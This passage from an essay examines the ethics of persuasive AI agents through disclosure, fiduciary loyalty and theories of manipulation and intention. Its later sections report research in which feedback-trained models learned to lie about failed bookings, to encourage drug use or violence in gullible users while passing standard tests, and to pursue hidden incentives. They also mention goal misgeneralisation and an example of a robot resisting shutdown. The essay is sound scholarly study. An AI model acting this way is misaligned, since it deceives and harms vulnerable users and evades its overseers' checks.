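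Fair rules don't make the two sides equal, however. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Both sides gave an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, but in some debates the opponent also received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 had the large advantage mentioned earlier over human opponents who lacked them. Human opponents who received them did not become significantly more persuasive.

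Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that a program may make better use of personal information than a person does. How much the information adds is less certain, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured only a small effect in political conversations. In a sale, knowing that the buyer needs a bicycle by Monday could help the agent far more than knowing his age. Allowing the buyer to reply doesn't give him comparable knowledge of the seller.

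### What happens when people know

Disclosure is the main practical remedy on this view, because people can't challenge influence they don't know about. But disclosure can make the program less persuasive, so Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allowed an exception to it.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested how disclosing that a partner is a bot affects cooperation. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. Roughly half of each group were told the truth about their partner, and the rest were misled. People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, but they cooperated less when they believed their partner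 was a bot, whether or not it was. Revealing the bot's nature lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

People did not lose this bias as they gained experience with cooperative bots. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference. The bias probably lowered participants' own earnings, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more.

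Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might let bots hide what they are. A bot can't ask for permission at the time, because the question would reveal that it is a bot, so society would have to agree on a policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to hide their gender. The comparison is imperfect, because the jury knows the screen is there and a musician's gender has no bearing on how well they play. A buyer has good reason to care whether he is haggling with a program that has learned from thousands of earlier buyers. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), favours a right to know in most situations, and at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

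Liu and colleagues' second experiment also seems to count against openness. They gave 24 people a file-updating task with an agent whose advice was always correct. Half used buttons marked "agree with agent" and "disagree with agent", and the others used "confirm" and "not confirm". Participants who had to agree or disagree with the agent rejected its advice more often, made more mistakes and felt less comfortable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to accept outside authority, and recommend that agents keep their influence subtle.

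The evidence does not fully support that recommendation. Both groups knew that an agent was advising them, so the experiment tested button wording, not disclosure. The difference in mistakes was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is a lenient standard. Most importantly, subtle influence helps only when the advice is good. When the agent gave wrong advice in the first experiment, people with the persuasive agent were more likely to press "do as agent says", which Liu and colleagues saw as a sign of blind trust.

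In other experiments, disclosure made little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages by GPT-4o on little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but it didn't significantly change how far the messages moved them. Compared with no label, the estimated difference was about a tenth of a point, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. Only older participants seemed to react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

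Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. A model argued with people about conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and this weakened the beliefs about equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI tool or a human expert.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the prisoner's dilemma. In the game, people had to guess how their partner would behave in the next round, so what the partner was could matter a great deal. Readers can judge an argument by its content, and discourse ethics says they should. If a sound argument remained convincing after people learned that a program had written it, disclosure would not have failed. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so their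 experiment doesn't show whether a label would help people resist false messages. Still, the findings weaken the case for relying on labels to protect people from persuasive agents.

People who see only an "AI" label also don't learn whose interests the message serves. Telling them about a conflict of interest may help more, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice more. The people they advised discounted it too little and did worse than when the conflict was hidden. Disclosure may not make a program feel entitled to exaggerate, but training could still push it to do so if exaggeration is rewarded.

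*Algorithmic seduction* gives another reason for doubt, arguing that rules about transparency and data protection fail to address how AI systems influence attention and self-control, or exploit moments of vulnerability. For example, a tired gambler may know that a message sent at midnight is meant to prompt a bet, and still place one.

### What the law makes agents disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, though EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to give systems already on the market a few more months to comply. Companies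 must tell people when they use a system that recognises emotions, but this covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not an agent that infers despair from what a client types.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Bots used only for customer service are exempt.

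None of these rules requires an agent to disclose whom it works for, what its maker rewards or what it knows about the person. Other laws cover some of these disclosures. EU consumer law treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if doing so would affect the average consumer's decision. Since 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots that advertise products in a conversation to label the advertisement and disclose the business ties behind it. Neither rule clearly covers a therapy agent whose maker rewards it for each session.

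### Questions for the seller and the therapist

The agent selling the bicycle should tell the buyer at the start that it is a program acting for the owner, especially on a marketplace site, where he might think it is a neutral adviser. It may then haggle and refuse to discuss the owner's lowest price. If the buyer asks whether anyone else has made an offer, it may tell the truth or decline to answer. It should be able to support its claims about the bicycle, and the buyer should be able to reach the owner if he doubts them. These duties would be a small burden for an honest seller, and the agent would still be a better-informed bargainer than most buyers.

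The therapy agent has to meet a higher standard because the client believes it shares his goal. Its maker can't satisfy the sincerity requirement while rewarding it for every session, even if each sentence the agent writes is true. Disclosing the reward would help, especially if the agent mentioned it whenever it suggested another session, but changing the reward would be better. Following Jacobs's *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, the agent should also avoid significantly blocking or burdening the client's options, make him aware of its influence and how it works, and serve both his interests and his own goals. In practice, he should be able to limit its reminders and agree with it early on how the therapy will end.

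The view relies heavily on the client's ability to object. A depressed client may lack the energy to question a program that seems kind to him, and may believe its explanation of why he needs another session. Someone else, such as a clinician, would then have to question it for him.

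## The view that an agent owes loyalty to the person it serves

On the loyalty view, the central wrong in persuasion by software is divided loyalty, in which an agent appears to serve one person while advancing someone else's goal. An agent can do this without stating anything false. A therapy agent is useful to a client only if it is on the client's side, as is a clinician who questions the agent on the client's behalf.

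Heckman and Wobbrock (2000), in *Put Your Best Face Forward*, raised the problem for humanlike sales agents in online shops. People tend to treat anything that moves and talks as alive, trust whoever claims to be a specialist, and grow attached to characters they meet often. The law lets sales staff praise their own goods on the assumption that reasonable customers will discount the praise, but a customer who sees the agent as a friend may not. One of their imagined agents, Astrology Ally, remembers users' birthdays and details of their lives, then sells them astrological investment advice.

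Heckman and Wobbrock wanted designers to judge every feature by the consumer's welfare, and to treat the consumer as an end and never as a means to profit or information. They recommended agents that explain their actions when asked, admit what they don't know, avoid unnecessary realism, and help users reach their own goals. Before adding a feature that profiles users, a designer should ask whether those users would want the shop to have that information.

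A duty of loyalty is too demanding for an ordinary shop. Every seller treats customers partly as a means to profit, and someone selling a bicycle has no duty to put the buyer's welfare before her own. But the duty seems about right for a program that a shopper consults for advice. Fiduciary law offers a way to tell these cases apart.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. Loyalty means putting that person's interests ahead of the fiduciary's own and any third party's. Care means being informed enough to act competently. A fiduciary must also disclose conflicts of interest and, where possible, remove them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for these duties. The first is that clients are vulnerable because they hand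 power to someone who knows more than they do. The second is that no contract could cover every decision a lawyer or fund manager will face, so the duties cover what it leaves out. Both reasons apply to software whose users accept terms they haven't read.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2015) extended the idea to companies that collect personal data, calling them "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, applied a similar idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and gives priority to users' interests. They don't think declaring a conflict is enough, because companies will either bury the declaration in their terms of use or repeat it so often that people dismiss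 it.

The common law requires human agents to "act loyally for the principal's benefit", a duty quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that loyalty and conflicts of interest are missing from computer science's account of agents. The belief-desire-intention design, for instance, includes an agent's goals but not the person those goals are supposed to serve. The article uses agency law to specify harms that makers should avoid, but doesn't propose applying the law directly to programs.

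Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a maker takes on fiduciary duties by undertaking to act in the user's interest. The agent's design can amount to such an undertaking, even if the terms of service deny it. An agent that expresses concern for a user and invites him to come back for advice encourages him to rely on its maker. The undertaking is stronger when the agent's role is more sensitive, when users disclose more, and when the relationship is meant to last longer. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) similarly bases the duty on humanlike design that signals attentiveness or expertise, and also places it on the companies behind the agent.

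### Conflicts of interest without harm

Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts trust funds into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her client had a right to a judgement that her own interest didn't influence. Correcting an agent's outputs is therefore not enough, since a company can train its agent to flatter users less and still have a reason to undo the change later.

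Whether a maker has such a conflict depends on what it optimises for:

- Measures of how much users benefit create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the maker knows that the ratings mislead and does nothing because a correction would cost engagement.
- Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest.

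The maker must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training, and by having outsiders review the results. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder here than in finance, because an agent trained to increase engagement has that goal built into how it forms its advice, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice. Changing the reward used in training is therefore a more credible remedy than separating staff.

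### When the maker, the paying business and the user differ

A loyal agent needs an identified principal. Benthall and Shekman make identifying the principal an early step in designing a fiduciary system and note that this isn't a purely technical question. A medical program might serve its patients' best interests while merely obeying the staff who operate it. The roles are rarely so clear in commercial agents. Heckman and Wobbrock described the comparison site MySimon as helping shoppers find what they wanted. Seven years later, Fasli (2007), in *On agent technology for e-commerce*, noted that comparison sites gave no impartial advice, because they listed vendors who paid to appear.

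Agents built on language models can be given instructions that the user can't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company could violate the duty of loyalty by giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a business's instructions above a user's. Lange assigns the duties to whoever controls the relevant decision, so a developer is responsible for the training and a business for the settings it chooses. A business can be an agent's principal, but then it shouldn't present the agent as the user's adviser. In Erickson's example, a user asks a platform for advice on small-business loans, and the platform has taken money from payday lenders. The agent would have to disclose the funding, and it could decline to advise if a conflict were harmful enough.

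An agent may also serve many users with competing interests. Trust law's duty of impartiality lets a trustee treat beneficiaries unequally, as long as self-interest or favouritism doesn't influence the decision. By that standard, a clinic's booking agent could give the last appointments of the week to the clients who need them most, but not to those who bring in the most money.

### What a loyal agent owes other people

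Loyalty to one person can harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user accidentally agrees to dine with a visiting secretary-general on the same night as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His agent solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal agent should give other people the weight its user would give them, with some required minimum. The minimum matters most because, without it, a selfish user's agent would be just as selfish.

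*AI Agents and the Law* recommends loyalty except where an action would break the law, and treats a developer's own harmlessness rules as interfering with loyalty. This leaves counterparties with too little protection, because much manipulation is legal. Sherwood's point about delegation also applies here, since an owner can't give her agent a right to deceive that she doesn't have. Loyalty determines whose goal the agent pursues, but the counterparty's claim to honesty limits how the agent may pursue it. Even if agents are loyal and honest, people with weaker agents could be at a disadvantage.

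### When the principal's wishes and interests conflict

The law has two models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the principal's directions, while under the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses discretion on the principal's behalf. Benthall and Shekman favour the second for AI, following Richards and Hartzog, who defend a duty against self-dealing by technology companies in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). Following instructions literally can fail users because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete, and the system's design can manipulate what users ask for. For example, an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while, in case the user deleted them by accident, departs from the literal instruction for the user's benefit.

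People's preferences also change with time. Most people mind waiting from today until tomorrow more than waiting one extra day a year from now, and a smoker may want a cigarette tonight but want to have quit by next year. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary agent could advise its principal as though the principal were more patient than he is.

An agent that acts in someone's best interests has to estimate what those interests are, and people's behaviour is the weakest evidence of their interests when they most need help to act well. The agent's maker can also choose a measure of those interests that suits the maker. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company, Zmeta, that defends an addictive service by arguing that engagement shows what users want. They suggest that a court could find this negligent, given what research has established about addiction.

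Erickson would have agents refuse illegal or highly unethical requests but otherwise inform and warn. Such an agent could answer a question about vaping, or suggest a helpline to someone who shows signs of problem gambling. Aguirre and colleagues similarly suggest that if a user rushing to hospital asks a self-driving car to exceed the speed limit by five miles per hour, the car could remind him of the law and let him accept responsibility. Informing and warning is a sensible default for persuasion. A loyal agent may object or suggest waiting, but it shouldn't deceive its principal or secretly work against his instructions. It can push harder if he asked it to, as when a smoker tells his agent to argue with him the next time he wants a cigarette.

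### Serving users and shareholders

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubt that fiduciary duties can fix companies whose business models depend on surveillance. Delaware law, which governs many American technology companies, requires directors to be loyal to shareholders. If profits depend on exploiting users, directors who also owed a duty to users could not fulfil both duties. Khan and Pozen also fear that talk of loyalty would make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

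The legal scholar Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, on the LPE Project's site, that the company and its directors are separate fiduciaries. The company would owe loyalty to users, while its directors owe it to shareholders, and corporate law routinely handles conflicts between such duties. He adds on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that fiduciary law has already adapted to industries such as asset management. Benthall and Shekman argue that directors must pursue profit within the law, and that if the law required loyalty to users, the penalties for disloyalty would hurt shareholders too.

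This largely answers the legal objection, but directors who are free to put users first may still not do so if the expected fine is smaller than the profit. Aguirre and colleagues therefore want companies' income to depend on whether people use an assistant, not on what it does for them. A company could achieve this by charging a subscription or including the assistant in the price of a phone. The assistant's maker would then have no reason to favour one shop over another. It would still have a reason to keep subscribers from leaving, which is a problem for any service that succeeds when people stop needing it.

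Lange responds to the worry about complacency by limiting the duty to extended relationships and proposing it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. That seems right, since loyal agents would do little to limit a company's power over its competitors.

### Accurate recommendations that leave shoppers worse off

Advice from an agent with no conflicts of interest may still not help. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show this with a mathematical model of three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. A shopping platform hosts two of them and earns commission on their sales. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two. An AI assistant has access to all three products and each shopper's preferences, and recommends the two that would benefit that shopper most, regardless of the platform's revenue.

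A shopper's true gain from a product is θ*q* − *p*, where *q* is its quality, *p* its price and θ how much she values quality. But when she compares two products, she underweights whichever attribute stands out less. If the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, she perceives her gain as

$$\delta\theta q - p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \delta \le 1$$

where a lower δ means a stronger distortion. Sellers anticipate all this when they set their prices.

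Suppose the products are photo-editing programs, the platform hosts A and C, and δ is 0.8. For one shopper, A is worth 190 euros, B 62 and C 48. These figures are invented, but the prices follow from the model, rounded to whole euros:

| What she compares | Price | True gain | Gain as she perceives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: A | 128 | 62 | 24 |
| Without AI: C | 16 | 32 | 22 |
| With the assistant: A | 111 | 79 | 41 |
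| With the assistant: B | 7 | 55 | 43 |

Without AI, the shopper buys A and gains 62 euros. With the assistant, she buys B, because the large price difference distracts her from how much better A is, and she gains only 55. She ends up worse off even though the assistant ranked A first and A had become cheaper. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. When the platform hosts A and C, shoppers as a group still gain from the assistant, so only some of them lose. This can happen in the model, but the model doesn't measure how often it happens in real shops.

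An agent that chooses for her would avoid the distorted comparison. At any fixed prices, she could not do worse than before. But sellers can charge more for quality when the agent gives it full weight. In the example, A's price rises to 139 euros and B's to 8. The agent correctly chooses B, and she gains 54.

A duty of loyalty that covers only the ranking is therefore too narrow. The assistant's ranking had no conflict of interest, so its failure was a lack of care. Its maker should test what people buy after seeing the recommendations, and have the assistant explain why A is worth its price to this shopper. Guo and colleagues also mention an assistant that would choose its shortlist to lead to the best purchase. That could help, but shoppers should know about it because it would steer them through the same bias. No single agent's loyalty can prevent sellers from raising their prices in response.

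Loyalty also has to cover the platform's choice of which kind of AI to offer, because that choice can involve a conflict of interest too. In the model, the platform earns at least as much from an agent that chooses for shoppers as from an assistant that recommends, and its most profitable AI design can leave shoppers as a group worse off than they were without AI.

### Loyalty in the bicycle sale and in therapy

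The agent selling the bicycle owes loyalty to the owner and honesty to the buyer. It must not offer to find the buyer the best deal, because that would suggest it was working for him. If the marketplace also gives the buyer an agent, neither agent may tell the other its principal's limit.

The agent could also be disloyal to the owner. Suppose the marketplace runs the agent and takes 10% of the price, and the owner's minimum price of 600 euros already accounts for this fee. As in the first bicycle example, the agent makes one final offer to a buyer whose maximum could be anywhere from 600 to 900 euros, and the owner does best at 750. The buyer has a 50% chance of accepting that price, so the marketplace expects to earn 37.50 euros. He is certain to accept 600, which earns the marketplace 60 euros but gains the owner nothing. An agent trained to increase the marketplace's fees would therefore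 sell at her minimum. The marketplace should train the agent on the owner's gain instead, and could remove its own conflict of interest by charging a flat listing fee.

By offering therapy, the maker of the therapy agent has committed to acting for the client, whoever pays. Rewarding the agent for each session breaks that commitment from the first session, because the agent would recommend another one whether or not it helped. This is true even though the client benefits from each added session up to the fifth. Disclosing the conflict doesn't excuse the maker, who can remove it by training the agent on clients' recovery. The maker should also stop charging by the session. A fixed price for a course of treatment would remove the reason to prolong it, although clinicians would then have to check that the maker didn't end it too early.

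The duty of care requires the maker to look for clients who are becoming dependent. Because this dependence may be visible only across months of conversations, the maker has to watch people closely in their most private moments, which Lange concedes is a form of power over them. If a client asks for a tenth session in a week, the agent should openly advise against it rather than pretend to be unavailable.

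## Whether manipulation requires an agent that intends it

An agent is disloyal if it pursues the wrong party's goal, so calling a program disloyal assumes that it can pursue goals. Many definitions of manipulation make the stronger assumption that the manipulator intends to influence someone. If these definitions are right and programs can't intend anything, then a shop agent that learned by trial and error to alarm its customers isn't manipulating them, and neither is its maker if nobody thought of the tactic. To avoid that conclusion, one has to show either that programs can intend things or that manipulation doesn't require intention.

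### Three accounts of machine intention

On the strictest account, only people can have intentions. Fogg held that a machine's intent comes from its makers, suppliers or users, and Johnson also traced a program's purposes back to people. This account keeps attention on the company, but it is of little use for judging a tactic that none of those people had in mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more generous account, the intentional stance. A chess player can predict a program's moves without reading its code by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good way to do so. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar standard. A system intends a behaviour if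 it "can be understood as" reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The paper stresses that this implies nothing about machine minds and doesn't excuse designers.

The weakness of this account is that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. An agent that writes "only two left" whenever two are left may be trying to hurry the buyer or just reporting the stock, and we can't tell which from its past messages.

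*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that can separate such explanations. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would serve it just as well, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still set the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he foresees but does not intend.

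### Applying the test to "only two left"

Suppose an online shop has forty bicycle helmets in stock, and its agent receives a reward of 1 for each sale. A plain description of the helmet leads 20 of every 100 visitors to buy. If the agent adds that only two are left, the same 20 buy and so do 10 others. (All the figures are invented.) The alternative action is the plain description. We now imagine that the plain description came with one effect of the scarcity remark at a time, and check whether it would do as well as the remark itself:

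| Effect guaranteed along with the plain description | Sales per 100 visitors | Did the agent intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | |
| Visitors believe that stock is low | 30 | Yes |
| The 10 extra visitors buy | 30 | Yes |
| Some visitors find the shop pushy | 20 | No |

The agent intended the extra sales, and it intended the belief as a means to them. Annoying people was a side effect. The test counts every necessary step towards a goal as intended, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and, in Ward's example, to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has done so.

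Some acts have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose the remark also makes the helmet look popular, and either belief by itself would raise sales only to 25. Guaranteeing one belief would not make the plain description as good as the remark, but guaranteeing both would, so the agent intended both. The full definition handles this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes *Y*, in the smallest set of situations *W*, that satisfies

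$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from its actual policy π, which here means making the remark. The right side is its expected utility from an alternative policy π̂ when, in the situations *W*, the outcomes in *Y* are fixed at what π would have produced. Requiring the smallest sets excludes the pushiness from *Y*.

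Read strictly, the definition also implies that the agent intended to mislead only ten of the hundred visitors, though it told them all the same thing. Twenty would have bought the helmet anyway, and seventy don't buy it whatever the agent writes, so fixing the belief in the other ten is enough to make the plain description as good as the remark. The definition seems too lenient here, because the agent couldn't tell which ten they were and had the same reason for making the remark to each visitor.

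The agent doesn't count as intending the belief to be false either, since a true belief that stock was low would have sold just as many helmets. But the same is true of most human liars, who would be happy if their story turned out to be true. A definition of deception therefore shouldn't require that the deceiver wanted the belief to be false. It is enough that the agent intended buyers to believe stock was low and had the figure showing it wasn't.

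### Testing an agent from outside

The calculation above relies on the agent's own estimates, which outsiders usually can't inspect. There may not even be a separate model to inspect, because many learning programs, as Burr and colleagues note, estimate the reward of an action directly, without working out its consequences. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test, which uses only behaviour. The tester fixes the outcome in the world and sees whether the agent changes what it does. For example, the shop could display its own low-stock warning beside each helmet. If the agent then dropped its remark, it had been making the remark to create the belief that stock was low. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always finds its best policy, whatever changes, and switches policy only when it gains by switching, though real agents only approximate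 this.

In a trial of the behavioural test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" rather than just name any fruit.

The test can also show that a program isn't pursuing the goal its makers intended. Researchers trained a program to collect the coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so it wasn't running to get the coin.

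The test is easy to misapply, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but a naive use of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. A tester has to change only the outcome, which is difficult when the only way to change it is to add another sentence.

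### Hidden influence and careless influence

Even a perfect test for whether an agent has intentions wouldn't show that manipulation requires them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that it does, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Persuasion and coercion are open, whereas manipulation is hidden, and people who discover it feel "played". Deception is one form of manipulation. Under this definition, the helmet remark counts as manipulation if someone intended it, since the visitor can't see the stockroom, but not if the agent can't have intentions and no employee thought of the remark.

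In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. If it had to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would count as a manipulator only if the buyer wasn't alert enough to notice. Susser and colleagues can answer that a salesman who is noticed has tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, but they have more trouble with open influence that succeeds. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

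Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Carelessness in this sense can be tested in much the same way as intention. If the helmet agent writes "only two left" as often when there are forty helmets as when there are two, it is indifferent to whether the remark gives the visitor a real reason to hurry. A veto on false statements would make it less indifferent.

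Klenk's account is very broad. An agent rewarded only for sales has no stake in whether buyers see the reasons for or against buying, so even a true remark about new brakes could count as manipulation if the agent would have made it whether or not it helped them see those reasons. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong; parents manipulate small children, for example. But this means that calling an agent manipulative tells us little about whether it is acting wrongly. His account still requires an aim, so it needs something like Ward's test before it can apply to a program.

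The philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues go further in *Manipulative Machines* and drop the requirement of intention altogether. In a summary for a Cardiff University blog, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they admit that this risks counting too much as manipulation. In their example, another person sets off in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a past relationship. That influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. They think an account that doesn't require intention can exclude such cases and still cover algorithms.

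Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation using four factors rather than a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. One factor can be present without another. An incentive exists when influencing people would raise a system's reward in training. The helmet agent has one, but a badly trained agent might never discover that claiming scarcity increases sales. A language model may also copy a manipulative phrase from the internet without any reward for it. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a program influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult because people's views change anyway.

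Carroll and colleagues also report the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that trains an agent on sales and never looks at how it sells fits that description, so it can manipulate its customers through the agent without having thought of any tactic.

### False signals that persist because they work

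Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, make the parallel argument that deception depends on what the deceived person comes to believe. They are replying to writers who denied that Paro, a furry robot seal used to comfort older people, deceives anyone, because its makers never meant people to take it for a real seal. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their bed to it, though the toymaker did not intend this. Similarly, the viceroy butterfly has the markings of the monarch, which birds avoid eating, though no butterfly intended the resemblance. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that deception is wrong when it does harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

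The viceroy butterfly has its markings because they mislead birds, which let the viceroys that looked most like monarchs survive to breed. But the doll was made to look like a baby for children's play, and the patient's mistake does not explain why it looks that way. Training an agent on sales is like the viceroy's case. If training makes the agent say "only two left" more often because visitors who believed it went on to buy, their false belief explains why the agent says it.

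This suggests that influence can be manipulative without being intended, if it persists because it gets round people's judgement. Daniel's case doesn't meet this condition if the way he was affected doesn't explain anything the other person did. The helmet agent's remark would meet it even if the agent had no model of its visitors and kept making the remark after they had paid. An agent that kept making the remark then would fail Ward's behavioural test for intention, as the CoinRun program did. So training can give an agent a manipulative habit without giving it an intention to manipulate.

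### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such habits experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

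The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. In the booking conversations, the tool failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to react badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy conversations, users tempted by drugs or violence rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging them.

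At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users do so, those whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising the other 98% properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the majority, so it got the most reward by telling the two groups apart. It still distinguished between them when the descriptions didn't identify the gullible users.

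Two safeguards worked poorly. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the harmful models, and the version that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original model.

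The experiment shows how an agent can acquire an aim that its makers didn't choose. The researchers chose approval as the reward, and nobody told the model to look for gullible people. But they also wrote the simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They argue that a small minority is enough to produce this behavior, which is plausible for therapy. The models were small by today's standards, though larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

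It is less clear that the model *intended* to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to deceive him. They do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Ward's test would be more informative. A tester could make it clear to the model that the user would approve of any reply, and see whether it still gave the harmful advice. If it did, approval would explain how the model acquired the habit but would not be its aim in the conversation.

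Some evidence comes from studies of real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes experiments by Shen and others in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday requests for advice, at least in the short term. Shen's agents already had those incentives, so the result shows that agents with hidden goals can influence people, but not that training will produce such goals. Akbulut's finding that Gemini used some manipulative cues without being told to is more relevant, though the researchers supplied the goal there too.

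### "The objective, or the effect"

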